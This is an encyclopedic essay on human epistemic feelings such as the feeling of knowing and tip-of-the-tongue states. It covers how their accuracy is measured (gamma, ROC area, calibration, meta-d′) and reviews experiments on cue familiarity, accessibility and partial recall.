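# Epistemic Feelings: How the Senses of Knowing, Rightness and Understanding Monitor Thought

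## What epistemic feelings are, and how their accuracy is measured

Epistemic feelings are experiences that seem to indicate how one's own remembering, reasoning or understanding is going. Examples include the sense that one is about to remember a name and the nagging sense, after a long sum, that one has made a mistake. Psychologists and philosophers also call them noetic or metacognitive feelings. Metacognition is broader and covers all the ways people assess and regulate their own thinking, including deliberate ones such as reasoning that one has always been bad with dates.

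Good contestants on quiz shows such as *University Challenge* and *Jeopardy* often press the buzzer before the answer has come to mind, because pressing first gives them an advantage. Fernandez Velasco and Loev, in *How ‘feelings about thinking’ help us navigate our world*, quote the philosopher Tom Whyman, a former contestant, who describes the feeling as "a knowing that you're going to know". Psychologists call this epistemic feeling the feeling of knowing. Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *The nature of epistemic feelings*, cites an estimate that it forms within 300 to 500 milliseconds, sooner than people can retrieve the answer.

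### Where the feelings fall in an act of thinking

Arango-Muñoz sorts epistemic feelings by when they arise in a mental act, such as remembering a capital city or checking a sum. The feeling of knowing comes before the act. It is the sense that one has an answer in memory but has not retrieved it yet, and its unpleasant counterpart is the feeling of uncertainty. During the search or calculation, a person may have a feeling of fluency, when it seems to run smoothly, or a feeling of difficulty, when it seems hard. At the end, the answer may bring a feeling of rightness, the sense that it is correct, or a feeling of error, the sense that something went wrong, often without any idea what. The feeling of forgetting, as when someone stops at the front door and pats their pockets, also comes at the end. So does the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person has failed to produce a particular word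 but feels sure of knowing it and of being about to recall it.

On this account each feeling also inclines the person towards a next step.

| Stage of the act | Positive feeling | Step it prompts | Negative feeling | Step it prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Feeling of knowing | Start | Feeling of uncertainty | Look for another strategy, such as looking the answer up |
| During | Feeling of fluency | Carry on | Feeling of difficulty | Switch strategy |
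| After | Feeling of rightness | Stop | Feeling of error, feeling of forgetting | Go back and revise |
| After a failed retrieval | Tip-of-the-tongue state | Try again | | |

The tip-of-the-tongue state is hard to place in this classification. Arango-Muñoz's table lists it as a positive feeling at the end of the act, but his text also lists it as a negative feeling that arises during the search. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science follows a later taxonomy, by Goupil and Proust (2023), and places it before the act, with the feeling of knowing. These accounts probably disagree less than they seem to, because someone who has just failed to recall an actor's name and is about to try again is at the end of one attempt and the start of another, encouraged by the sense that the name is in memory and annoyed at being unable to recall it.

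The table also has no row for the sense of understanding, the experience of having grasped how or why something is so. *Epistemic Feelings, Epistemic Emotions* (Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian, 2014) describes it as an intellectual satisfaction that moves a person to accept an explanation, which would group it with the feeling of rightness. The paper lists many other candidates, including déjà vu, curiosity, and the sense that a remembered scene lies in the past, but does not claim that all of them are genuine epistemic feelings. Which feelings belong in the category, and whether they are emotions, remains unsettled.

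The phrase "feeling of knowing" has two uses. Josef Hart, who ran the first experiment on the subject in 1965, asked people about items they had just tried and failed to recall, and many researchers followed him. Lynne Reder applied the phrase to a rapid impression that comes before any attempt at recall, as in the quiz contestant's case. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) sets out both uses and tests the rapid kind. Participants saw an arithmetic problem and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and working it out, a deadline meant to be too short for anyone to retrieve the answer first. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian prefer Reder's usage because a feeling of knowing that follows a failed attempt looks too much like a tip-of-the-tongue state. The two still differ, because after a failed search one can feel that the answer is in memory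 without feeling that it is about to arrive.

Philosophers ordinarily count a belief as knowledge only if it is true and held on good grounds. The feeling of knowing, as Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian point out, concerns only whether one can retrieve a piece of information from memory, whether or not that information is true or well founded. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel confident when asked for the capital and answer "Sydney" without effort. The feeling accurately predicted retrieval, even though the answer is wrong.

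Most of these experiences are faint. In 1890 the American philosopher and psychologist William James described a "fringe" of consciousness, the dimly perceived surroundings of whatever a person is attending to. He held that its most important element was the "feeling of harmony or discord, of a right or wrong direction in the thought". Bruce Mangan, who revived the idea a century later, argued that the feelings are faint because working memory, which holds what one is currently thinking about, has little room, so an evaluation of how things are going should take up very little of it. This faintness makes the feelings hard to study, because asking people about something at the edge of their attention moves it to the centre.

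### Monitoring and control

Most researchers describe how these feelings work using terms from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. Remembering, perceiving and reasoning happen at the object level, and the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, which updates the model, and control is the flow down, which starts, continues, changes or ends object-level processes.

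Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives no information about the other end, so control without monitoring gives the meta-level no information about the object level. Monitoring is possible without control, but it has no effect on the object level. The relation is also asymmetric, because the object level has no model of the meta-level. Without that asymmetry, there would be no reason to call either level "meta". For example, two department heads who tell each other about their departments monitor each other, but neither is at a higher level.

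Nelson and Narens use the example of a student preparing for an examination. She decides how well she needs to know the material, judges which items will be hard, and studies each one until it seems learned. In the examination, a quick feeling of knowing makes her start searching for an answer. If she doesn't find one, a persisting feeling of knowing keeps her searching, and Nelson and Narens report that people search longer when the feeling is stronger. Both uses of "feeling of knowing" thus have a place in the scheme. When she finds an answer, her confidence in it determines whether she writes it down. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian place epistemic feelings in this scheme as outputs of monitoring that guide control.

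Control depends on monitoring even when the monitoring is inaccurate, so a student who feels ready too early will stop studying too early. In a 1988 experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students stopped when they felt ready, but then recalled 49 per cent of the items. The experiment allowed only one round of study per item, and Nelson and Narens leave open whether people who return to their material several times do better.

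Epistemic feelings, at least those about memory, probably draw on different things rather than on one general ability that is good in some people and poor in others. Nelson and Narens present evidence that judgments of how easy an item will be to learn, how well one has learnt it, and whether one knows an item that won't come to mind correlate only weakly with one another. Studies therefore measure the accuracy of one kind of judgment in one kind of task, because the accuracy of metacognition as a whole is too broad a question.

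### What an experiment records

No instrument can measure a feeling of knowing directly, so researchers infer it from what people say when asked about it. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the procedure that dozens of experiments have borrowed from Hart. A participant fails to answer a general-knowledge question (such as which planet is the largest in the solar system), predicts whether he or she would recognise the answer, and then takes a multiple-choice test on it. Researchers record the prediction and infer the feeling that may have prompted it.

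Nelson and Narens defend the use of introspective reports by comparing introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers assumed that the telescope showed the sky as it was, whereas a specialist in optics points it at objects whose properties are already known to find out where it distorts. Psychologists around 1900 trusted introspection as those astronomers trusted the telescope. Nelson and Narens propose to check it for distortions instead, and to treat each report as behaviour that needs explaining.

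Some of the distortion arises when people report the feeling. If two answers come to mind with a strong sense of rightness but the experimenter accepts only one, the participant will report low confidence because the other answer may be correct, even though neither felt doubtful. Nelson and Narens suspect that this happens fairly often. When people retook a test without further study, they correctly answered 29 per cent of the items they had previously got wrong, compared with 5 per cent of those they had left blank. For the items they got wrong, the right answer may have been their second choice on the first test.

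A rating may also depend little on any feeling. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes monitoring based on experience from monitoring based on concepts, meaning beliefs about one's abilities. A student who believes she is bad at mathematics may rate her confidence in a solution at 40 per cent even though working it out felt smooth. Participants also have to rate every item, but Arango-Muñoz thinks that feelings arise only when thinking goes noticeably better or worse than usual. If he is right, many of the ratings in these data sets don't reflect any feeling.

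The wording of the question also affects people's ratings. In 2004, Koriat and colleagues showed people 60 word pairs and asked how many they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. The predictions barely changed with the delay, unless one person estimated for several delays at once or the question asked about forgetting instead of remembering. Arango-Muñoz takes the effect of asking about forgetting as a sign that the concept helps to produce a feeling that would not otherwise arise. A simpler explanation is that the word reminded people that memories fade, and they adjusted their estimates. Ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. Choices like the 850-millisecond one can't either, because they don't require verbal reports but also don't show whether the chooser felt anything.

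Judgments can also be consistent without being accurate. In Nelson and Narens's first experiment, in 1976, people saw pairs of numbers and words once each and then judged which of the missing answers they were most likely to recognise. They gave nearly the same judgments when asked again, but the judgments had almost no relation to what they later recognised. For a while the two researchers compared this to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. They eventually concluded that seeing each pair only once had left too little in long-term memory to monitor.

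### Discrimination and calibration

With a list of confidence ratings and a record of which answers were right, a researcher can compute two kinds of accuracy that have surprisingly little to do with each other. Discrimination, which many papers call "resolution" or "metacognitive sensitivity", is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of success. To illustrate both, suppose a woman answers ten questions and says how confident she is in each answer.

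| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The traditional measure of discrimination in memory research is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, a correlation that uses only the order of the ratings. One pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which here makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. In 4 × 3 = 12 of them the right answer has the higher confidence. In 2 × 1 = 2 the wrong answer has it. The other ten pairs are ties, and gamma leaves them out:

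gamma = (12 − 2) / (12 + 2) = 10/14 ≈ 0.71

A value of 1 means that wrong answers never receive higher confidence than right ones, and 0 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The other common measure is the area under the ROC curve (the letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar engineering). Here one sets a bar and counts what clears it. With the bar at 90 per cent, 4 of the 6 right answers clear it, a hit rate of 0.67, and so does 1 of the 4 wrong ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.25. With the bar at 60 per cent everything clears it, and with the bar above 90 per cent nothing does. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate gives the points (0, 0), (0.25, 0.67) and (1, 1), and the area beneath the lines that join them is

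(0.25 × 0.67) / 2 + 0.75 × (0.67 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.08 + 0.63 ≈ 0.71

The area is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half, which here gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. An area of 0.5 is chance level. The two measures agree to two decimals only by coincidence, because they run on different scales.

Gamma and the area under the curve can differ widely. Suppose the woman had said 90 per cent for one right answer and 60 per cent for the other nine answers. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair that isn't a tie, so gamma is a perfect 1, but the area falls to 0.58. Fleming and Lau (2014) argue more generally, in *How to measure metacognition*, that gamma mixes a person's discrimination with their overall readiness to express high or low confidence, and they therefore recommend the area under the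 curve instead.

Calibration needs the actual percentages. The woman's average stated confidence is 75 per cent and she got 60 per cent right, so she is overconfident by 15 points. Expected calibration error looks at each level of confidence separately. At 90 per cent she was right 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.10, and at 60 per cent she was right 40 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each level holds half of the answers:

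calibration error = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

The two figures match because she was overconfident at both levels. If she had got three right at 90 per cent and four right at 60 per cent, she would have been 30 points overconfident at the first level and 20 points underconfident at the second. These gaps would have nearly cancelled in the average, leaving her only 5 points overconfident overall, but her calibration error would have been 0.25.

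If she gives the same ten answers but says 80 per cent where she said 90, and 40 where she said 60, her calibration becomes perfect. Gamma and the area stay the same, because the order of her ratings has not changed. If she says 60 per cent for all ten, she is again perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust. According to Nelson and Narens, people are usually overconfident about what they have just recalled, to about the same degree drunk as sober, though their calibration is sometimes nearly perfect.

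### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

Discrimination is also hard to compare between people or tasks because it depends partly on how difficult the task is for each person. Someone who can't see which of two patches of light is brighter will still guess right about half the time, but no amount of self-knowledge could pick out the lucky guesses. When the difference between the patches grows, the same evidence improves both the choice and the confidence rating, so the area under the curve rises even though the person has become no better at self-assessment.

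Maniscalco and Lau's measure meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") addresses this. Signal detection theory expresses how well a person tells the two patches apart as a number, d′. From d′, the theory predicts how well an ideal judge of their own choices could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's d′ gives what Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the evidence behind the choices was lost by the time the person gave the ratings. The calculation requires choices between two options, so it can't be run on the ten quiz answers above.

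Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures, including gamma, the area and the meta-d′ ratio, on existing data sets. To check that they measure the right thing, he altered a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones, and all 17 measures dropped. The drop was much easier to detect in large samples. With 2 per cent of the ratings altered, it averaged about a third of a standard deviation in batches of 50 answers and a full standard deviation in batches of 400, which suggests that a score based on ten answers is very imprecise. Fleming and Lau criticise gamma because it is influenced by people's general readiness to express confidence, but Rahnev found that this influence was weak across the measures. Task performance strongly influenced many of them. Most also had poor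 test-retest reliability, so a person's score in one session is an unreliable guide to their score in the next.

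## How the feeling of knowing is produced

Someone who can't recall an actor's name but is sure they would recognise it is judging what is in their memory without having retrieved the answer. These judgments are often wrong, but they are more accurate than chance. Psychologists have offered three explanations. People might detect the stored answer directly, react to how familiar the question is, or react to whatever comes to mind as they search. Researchers have largely given up on direct detection, and there is good evidence that both the familiarity of the question and the results of the search contribute.

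### Direct access to memory

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. When people could not recall an answer, they could predict fairly well whether they would recognise it. Hart explained this by proposing a monitor that checks whether an item is in memory, which he thought people need because retrieval is unreliable. If the monitor detects the answer, the person can keep searching and needn't learn it again; otherwise, they can stop and get the information elsewhere.

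Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, defends Hart's idea against the objection that a monitor could only find out that an answer is in memory by retrieving it. He compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files, so a user can check whether a file exists without opening it.

On Hart's account, monitoring and retrieval are separate processes, so a person who is stuck on a wrong name could still sense that the right one is in memory. The account also easily explains why the feeling is accurate, and for years many researchers took its accuracy as evidence for the monitor. But the feeling would also be accurate if it relied on an indirect clue that usually accompanies a stored answer. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can try to strengthen the feeling without adding the answer to memory.

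### The familiarity of the question

In 1987, Lynne Reder made the words of some general-knowledge questions more familiar before asking them. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) describe her procedure in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*. Participants first judged the frequency of a series of words, some of which later appeared in the questions. They then felt more often that they could answer those questions, but were no more likely to recall or recognise the answers. Psychologists use the term cue familiarity for the explanation that the feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the question or prompt, which they call the cue.

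Reder and Ritter's *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) uses arithmetic to test whether familiarity with a question can produce a feeling of knowing. Participants chose quickly between retrieving an answer and calculating it, a task that Schunn and colleagues later adopted. People who had already seen 25 + 39 were more likely to claim that they could retrieve the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, neither of which they had seen before. Having learnt that 25 + 39 is 64 doesn't help anyone retrieve 975, the answer to 25 × 39, so a feeling based on detecting the answer in memory should not have arisen. The more often participants had seen the parts of a problem, the more often they claimed they could retrieve its answer, whether or not it was in memory.

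Reder and Ritter concluded that the early feeling does not come only from people retrieving an answer, or part of one, before they make the choice. Schunn and colleagues' experiment supports this conclusion, because repeated exposure to a problem increased the feeling even under the 850-millisecond deadline.

In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992), Schwartz and Metcalfe varied the prompt and the answer separately. Participants learned pairs of words, a prompt and an answer. They had rated half of the prompts for pleasantness beforehand, which made those prompts more familiar. They either read each answer or generated it themselves, and generating a word makes it easier to remember. Generating the answers improved recall but did not affect the feeling of knowing, while rating the prompts increased the feeling but did not affect recall.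 If the feeling came from detecting the answer in memory, generating the answers should have increased it.

A year later Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim gave people two lists of word pairs to learn, one after the other. When the second list reused the prompts of the first, people who had failed to recall an answer felt more confident that they would recognise it. Reusing the answers did not affect their confidence. Familiarity also affects the sense of not knowing. Other researchers found that when they made unanswerable questions more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed to know the answer.

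These experiments are strong evidence against a monitor that responds only to the answer, but they don't show that familiarity alone produces the feeling. Making a prompt more familiar may also bring more associations to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim's experiments, reusing the prompts also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. In another study, people who had recently seen the names of other cities in a US state felt more confident about recognising its capital, perhaps because the state seemed more familiar or because they had more cities to choose from. Schwartz and Metcalfe found one exception to their main result when they used general-knowledge questions and presented the extra words after the first attempt at recall. Seeing the answer then increased the feeling, and so did seeing words from the question.

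### What comes to mind during the search

Asher Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know something by what comes to mind when they search for it. Someone trying to remember a name may come up with its first letter, a similar name, or the occasion on which they first heard it. If the search fails, they extrapolate from these fragments. The more that has come to mind, the more likely it seems that the name will follow. On this account, which Koriat calls the accessibility model, people can't directly tell whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling of knowing too.

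Earlier experiments could not test this, because they counted only correct fragments. In 1973 Blake showed people three-letter strings and later made them report three letters, guessing if necessary. People felt they would recognise the string in 32 per cent of the trials where none of their letters were correct, and in 73 per cent of those where two were. Koriat objects that this explains very little, because if the number of correct letters produces the feeling, people must somehow tell which of their letters are correct, and that ability is as puzzling as the feeling of knowing.

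Koriat therefore let people report only the letters they remembered. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string they named the ink colours of words for 18 seconds, to keep them from rehearsing it. They then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing if any letter was wrong. They also rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time.

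| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

Koriat then compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When students reported more wrong letters, their feeling of knowing was stronger in 19 of 20 comparisons, but their recognition was poorer in 15 of 19. Two students each had a trial on which they reported four letters, all wrong. Both had repeated the string from the previous trial exactly, and their ratings averaged 90. Two trials are very few, but it is hard to see what a monitor could have detected in them.

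Correct letters strengthened the feeling somewhat more than wrong ones. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to ease of retrieval, though it could also be taken as evidence for direct access. In a second experiment, with 24 students and strings of five letters, he timed how quickly they began to answer. They started sooner when their letters were correct, and for the same number of letters they gave higher ratings after quick starts (43.1) than after slow ones (38.8). So speed can be an indirect sign that the letters are correct.

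### Why the feeling is usually accurate, and when it fails

The feeling of knowing predicts later recognition even though wrong fragments strengthen it too, because most of what comes to mind is correct. In both of Koriat's experiments, 88.8 per cent of the letters that students reported were right. In the first, the gamma correlation with later recognition was 0.55 for the feeling and 0.58 for the number of letters reported. Counting the letters, without knowing which were correct, would thus have predicted recognition about as well as the students did.

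Suppose a man feels that he knows the answer whenever any answer comes to mind, and that the same answers come to mind when he tries again later. On a hard quiz of 100 questions, he thinks of an answer to 10, and 9 are right. On an easier quiz, he thinks of an answer to 60, and 30 are right. He knows much more of the second quiz, but his feeling of knowing is more accurate on the first, where it is followed by a correct answer nine times in ten rather than one time in two. The accuracy of the feeling depends on the proportion of his answers that are correct and has little to do with the proportion of questions he can answer.

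In practice, good memory and accurate feelings of knowing often go together. Koriat divided the students in his first experiment into those who recognised more than 70 per cent of the strings and those who recognised fewer. The average gamma was 0.67 for the better group and 0.40 for the other. This may be because the letters the better group remembered were more often correct, and so gave them better evidence, rather than because they had a special talent for self-assessment.

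Questions that bring plausible wrong answers to mind should then make the feeling unreliable. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, many chosen because they tend to mislead people. The students wrote down an answer if they had one and estimated their chances of picking the right answer from four options. Fourteen students answered the question about the first Roman emperor, and all were wrong (it was Augustus). Only six answered the question about Bob Dylan's original surname, but all were right (it was Zimmerman).

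The students' average estimate was 94.8 per cent after a right answer, 84.2 per cent after a wrong one and 59.1 per cent when they had written nothing. The feeling after a wrong answer was thus much closer to the feeling after a right answer than to the feeling after no answer. When students wrote nothing, they gave higher estimates for questions that many of their classmates had answered, rightly or wrongly. Koriat takes this to mean that such questions bring fragments to mind even in people who don't arrive at an answer.

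Of the 95 questions, 52 drew mostly right answers and 37, the misleading ones, drew mostly wrong answers. The average gamma correlation between the feeling of knowing and recognition was 0.69 for the 52 and −0.05 for the misleading questions. When students were most confident about the misleading questions, they put their chance of recognising the answer at 94.3 per cent on average but recognised only 30.5 per cent, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

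When Koriat counted only the questions that a student had left blank, gamma was still 0.50 for the ordinary questions and −0.05 for the misleading ones, so students' unwillingness to give up wrong answers they had already written does not fully explain the gap. This is strong evidence for accessibility over direct access, because a monitor that detected the right answer should not fail specifically on questions that bring wrong answers to mind.

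Koriat had expected a negative correlation for the misleading questions, meaning that people with stronger feelings of knowing would be less likely to recognise the answer. He suggests that the first experiment did not show this because a few people had strong feelings for good reasons. Someone who has lived in Canberra, for example, will confidently and correctly name it as the capital of Australia. His second experiment used quicker judgments and only two options in the recognition test, which gave performance more room to fall below chance. Across the two experiments, the correlation for misleading questions was zero or negative.

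### How familiarity and accessibility combine

Koriat and Levy-Sadot noticed that some kinds of question give people a false feeling of knowing only when the subject is familiar. When Israeli students were asked which US state Yale University is in, none gave the right answer, but 42 per cent gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chances of recognising the right state at 45 per cent, but only 8 per cent did recognise it. When another group was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in, nobody answered, and they rightly felt that they didn't know. Both groups could have considered the same 50 states, but only the familiar name prompted people to do so.

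Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity acts first. If a question seems familiar enough, a person starts to search their memory, and the fragments they retrieve strengthen or weaken the feeling of knowing. If the question seems unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the number of possible answers has little effect on the feeling.

One experiment used 18 sets of four questions. The questions in each set paired a familiar or an unfamiliar subject with a category that brought many or few candidate answers to mind.

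| | Few candidates | Many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | Choreographer of *Swan Lake* | Composer of *Swan Lake* |
| Unfamiliar subject | Choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph* | Composer of *The Legend of Joseph* |

If people worked out their chances rationally, they might be less confident about composers, since there are more composers to confuse with the right one. The accessibility model predicts the opposite, because more names come to mind. Forty students answered what they could and then estimated their chances of recognising each answer among four options. Their estimates averaged 49 per cent for familiar subjects and 33 per cent for unfamiliar ones, and 45 per cent for large categories and 38 per cent for small ones. As the researchers had predicted, category size mattered much more when the subject was familiar.

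Students also recalled slightly more right answers to some types of question than to others, so their feelings of knowing might have come from detecting answers in memory. Koriat and Levy-Sadot looked separately at the eight sets in which nobody had recalled a right answer, and found that the feelings still varied with the wording of the question in the same way. Recognition across all the questions was also close to chance, at 27.6 per cent, so the students had hardly any correct answers in memory to detect.

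The experiments give less support to the proposed order of events. In the next one, 60 students decided whether to bet that they could choose the right answer from two options. Half decided as soon as they had read the question, taking 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait 10 seconds. Those who decided quickly bet on 48 per cent of the questions about large categories and 35 per cent of those about small ones, although category size should have made little difference to them if accessibility acts only after a search. Another 20 students, pressed to decide even faster, took 1.7 seconds and also bet more often on large categories (55 per cent against 48).

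As Koriat and Levy-Sadot had predicted, category size and familiarity combined differently in the quick and delayed decisions, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They suggest that merely reading a question about a large category brings some associations to mind automatically, before any deliberate search. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and these experiments don't test it separately. In experiments where people learn lists of words, however, prompts with more associations tend to produce a weaker feeling of knowing, and Koriat and Levy-Sadot could not explain why.

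In their revised account, a question's familiarity, and perhaps the associations it automatically brings up, produce a quick first feeling as a person reads it. If that feeling is very weak, the person may say "don't know" at once. Otherwise the person searches memory, and the feeling changes with how much comes to mind and how easily. Later, the person may reason about the fragments themselves, for example by noticing that two names that came to mind can't both be right. The result is then closer to a deliberate judgment than to a feeling.

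### Choosing whether to search, calculate or look it up

Reder found that people judge whether they can recall an answer faster than they recall it, so the initial feeling of knowing comes early enough to help them decide whether to search memory at all. Someone who finds a sum unfamiliar can calculate it straight away, or save time on an unfamiliar geography question by looking up the answer.

Relying on familiarity is quick but sometimes misleading. Someone who has seen 25 + 39 several times may search memory for the answer to 25 × 39, find nothing and have to calculate it, which wastes little time. A false sense of not knowing may be worse, because a person who gives up immediately never finds out that the answer was in memory.

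According to Koriat, finding part of an answer, such as the first letter of a missing word, encourages people to keep searching for the rest. Further searching may bring up more fragments, which change the feeling of knowing again. In Hart's account, by contrast, a person consults the monitor once, before deciding whether to search.

Response times can't show exactly when the first feeling arises, because they include the time it takes to read the question and press a key. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber's *Knowing we know before we know* (2009) therefore combined the arithmetic task with recordings of event-related potentials, changes in the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp, that follow an event such as the appearance of a problem. Participants saw a series of problems, some of them many times, so the researchers could follow the signals that accompany the feeling over time.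 The estimate of 300 to 500 milliseconds for the feeling of knowing is far shorter than the 1.7 seconds that Koriat and Levy-Sadot's fastest group took to read a question and respond. These recordings can show when the brain starts to treat a familiar problem differently from a new one but, like the timed choices, can't show whether the person feels anything.

The speed of these processes may also explain why the feeling seems to come from direct contact with the answer. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argues that people draw the inference automatically and without intending to, and are aware only of the resulting feeling, which they can then use to control what they do next. Someone who decides to search memory for the answer to 25 × 39 feels that they know it, but is not aware of having inferred this from seeing the same two numbers a few minutes earlier.

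## Tip-of-the-tongue states

When people can't recall a word, the feeling of knowing it sometimes sharpens into a sense that it is about to come to mind. Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concluded that nearly everyone has such states, about once a week, that people's names often trigger them, and that people recall the word during the experience about half of the time. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe how one of them sat across an aeroplane aisle from a famous actor. He could list the actor's films and some of his characters' names, but took a while to recall the name Robert Duvall.

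In a tip-of-the-tongue state, people can't recall a word but feel sure they know it. Many researchers have assumed that whatever keeps the word from coming also produces the feeling. Cleary and Schwartz explain the failure and the feeling separately, because people can fail to recall a word they know without feeling that it is close.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

Roger Brown and David McNeill, two Harvard psychologists, first watched for the state in themselves. One of them, trying to recall the street where a relative lived, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord, when the name was Cornish. All four names begin with "Co" and have two syllables, with the stress on the first. After several months they had fewer than a dozen good cases, so they decided to provoke the state by reading people the definitions of rare words. In a trial with nine people, the state was easy to spot because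 anyone in it seemed to be in "mild torment, something like the brink of a sneeze".

In the main experiment of *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read 56 students the definitions of 49 words, including apse, nepotism and sampan. Students who couldn't think of the word, but felt sure they knew it and were about to remember it, raised their hands. They guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and wrote down any other words that came to mind, noting whether each resembled the missing word in sound or in meaning. For sampan, a flat-bottomed boat, the words similar in sound included Saipan, Siam and sarong, and those similar in meaning included barge and houseboat. The experimenters then read out the word, and the students said whether it was the one they had been looking for.

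The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Brown and McNeill could check the guesses in 233 of them, because the student either accepted the word that the experimenters read out or had already recalled the intended word. The experimenters used the words similar in meaning as a rough baseline.

| Feature of the missing word | Direct guesses that were right | Similar-sounding words that shared it | Words of similar meaning that shared it |
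|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 57% | 49% | 8% |
| Number of syllables | 57% | 48% | 20% |

The syllable result is less impressive than it looks, because a student who always guessed three syllables would have been right 42 per cent of the time. Chance accuracy is much lower for first letters. But the 57 per cent figure for first letters may be a little too high, since the paper's own breakdown of those guesses adds up to 117 right out of 233, or 50 per cent.

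The evidence about stress is weaker. Brown and McNeill did not ask people to guess the stress, so they compared the missing words with the similar-sounding words that came to mind instead. Only 49 pairs were usable, and in 37 of them the main stress fell on the same syllable in both words. Because some pairs came from the same student or the same missing word, the usual significance test does not apply. Brown and McNeill suspected that people knew the stress, but they weren't sure.

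Students guessed the first letter correctly more often when they were close to finding the word. Their guesses were right 42 per cent of the time when they only recognised the word on hearing it, 56 per cent when they recalled it before the experimenters read it out, and 66 per cent when they recalled a different word from the one the experimenters had in mind.

Brown and McNeill did not question students who couldn't recall a word but weren't in a tip-of-the-tongue state, so they could not show that people in the state know more about the missing word. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) added that comparison and found that people in the state did produce more correct fragments. Koriat and Lieblich (1975) later argued that only the high rate of correct first letters is good evidence of how people store particular words, because people can work out other parts from the meaning. For example, someone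 looking for the word for a stamp collector can guess that it ends in "-ist" without remembering anything about "philatelist".

Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience*, raised a more serious doubt about whether people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can recall parts of the missing word. Most earlier studies had divided the number of correct fragments by the number of questions, so people who guessed more often scored higher. When Huebert and colleagues divided by the number of guesses instead, they found that people in the state guessed more often but no more accurately. Averaged across several experiments, according to Scientific American, first-letter guesses were right about 11 per cent of the time in the state and 8 per cent otherwise, but people believed their guess was right 58 per cent of the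 time in the state and 7 per cent otherwise.

Eleven per cent is far below the 50 per cent that Brown and McNeill found. They scored only the states in which the student turned out to have a word in mind, but that can't explain the whole gap, because their rate would still have been 32 per cent if every guess in the other 127 states had been wrong. Their students may also have been more willing to accept a word as the one they were looking for if it began with the letter they had just guessed. But this can't have affected the 36 cases where students recalled the word before hearing it, and 20 of those guesses were right. So people probably do sometimes have a real fragment of the word, particularly when they are about to recall it, but they are far too confident that they have one.

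### Why the word fails to come

Brown and McNeill compared memory for words to a deck of cards, each with a definition and a spelling. Someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state for "sextant" has found the right card and can read the definition, but can make out only the first and last letters and the number of syllables. Searching for other words with those features brings up "secant" and "sextet", which the person rejects because they mean something else.

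Burke, MacKay, Worthley and Wade proposed the transmission deficit model in 1991, and it has guided much of the research since. In this model, memory stores a word's meaning and its sounds separately. To say the word, a person must activate its meaning, and the activation must spread along links to the sounds. If the links are weak, too little activation gets through, and the speaker has the full meaning but at most a few of the sounds. Links weaken with age and when people seldom use a word or haven't used it lately.

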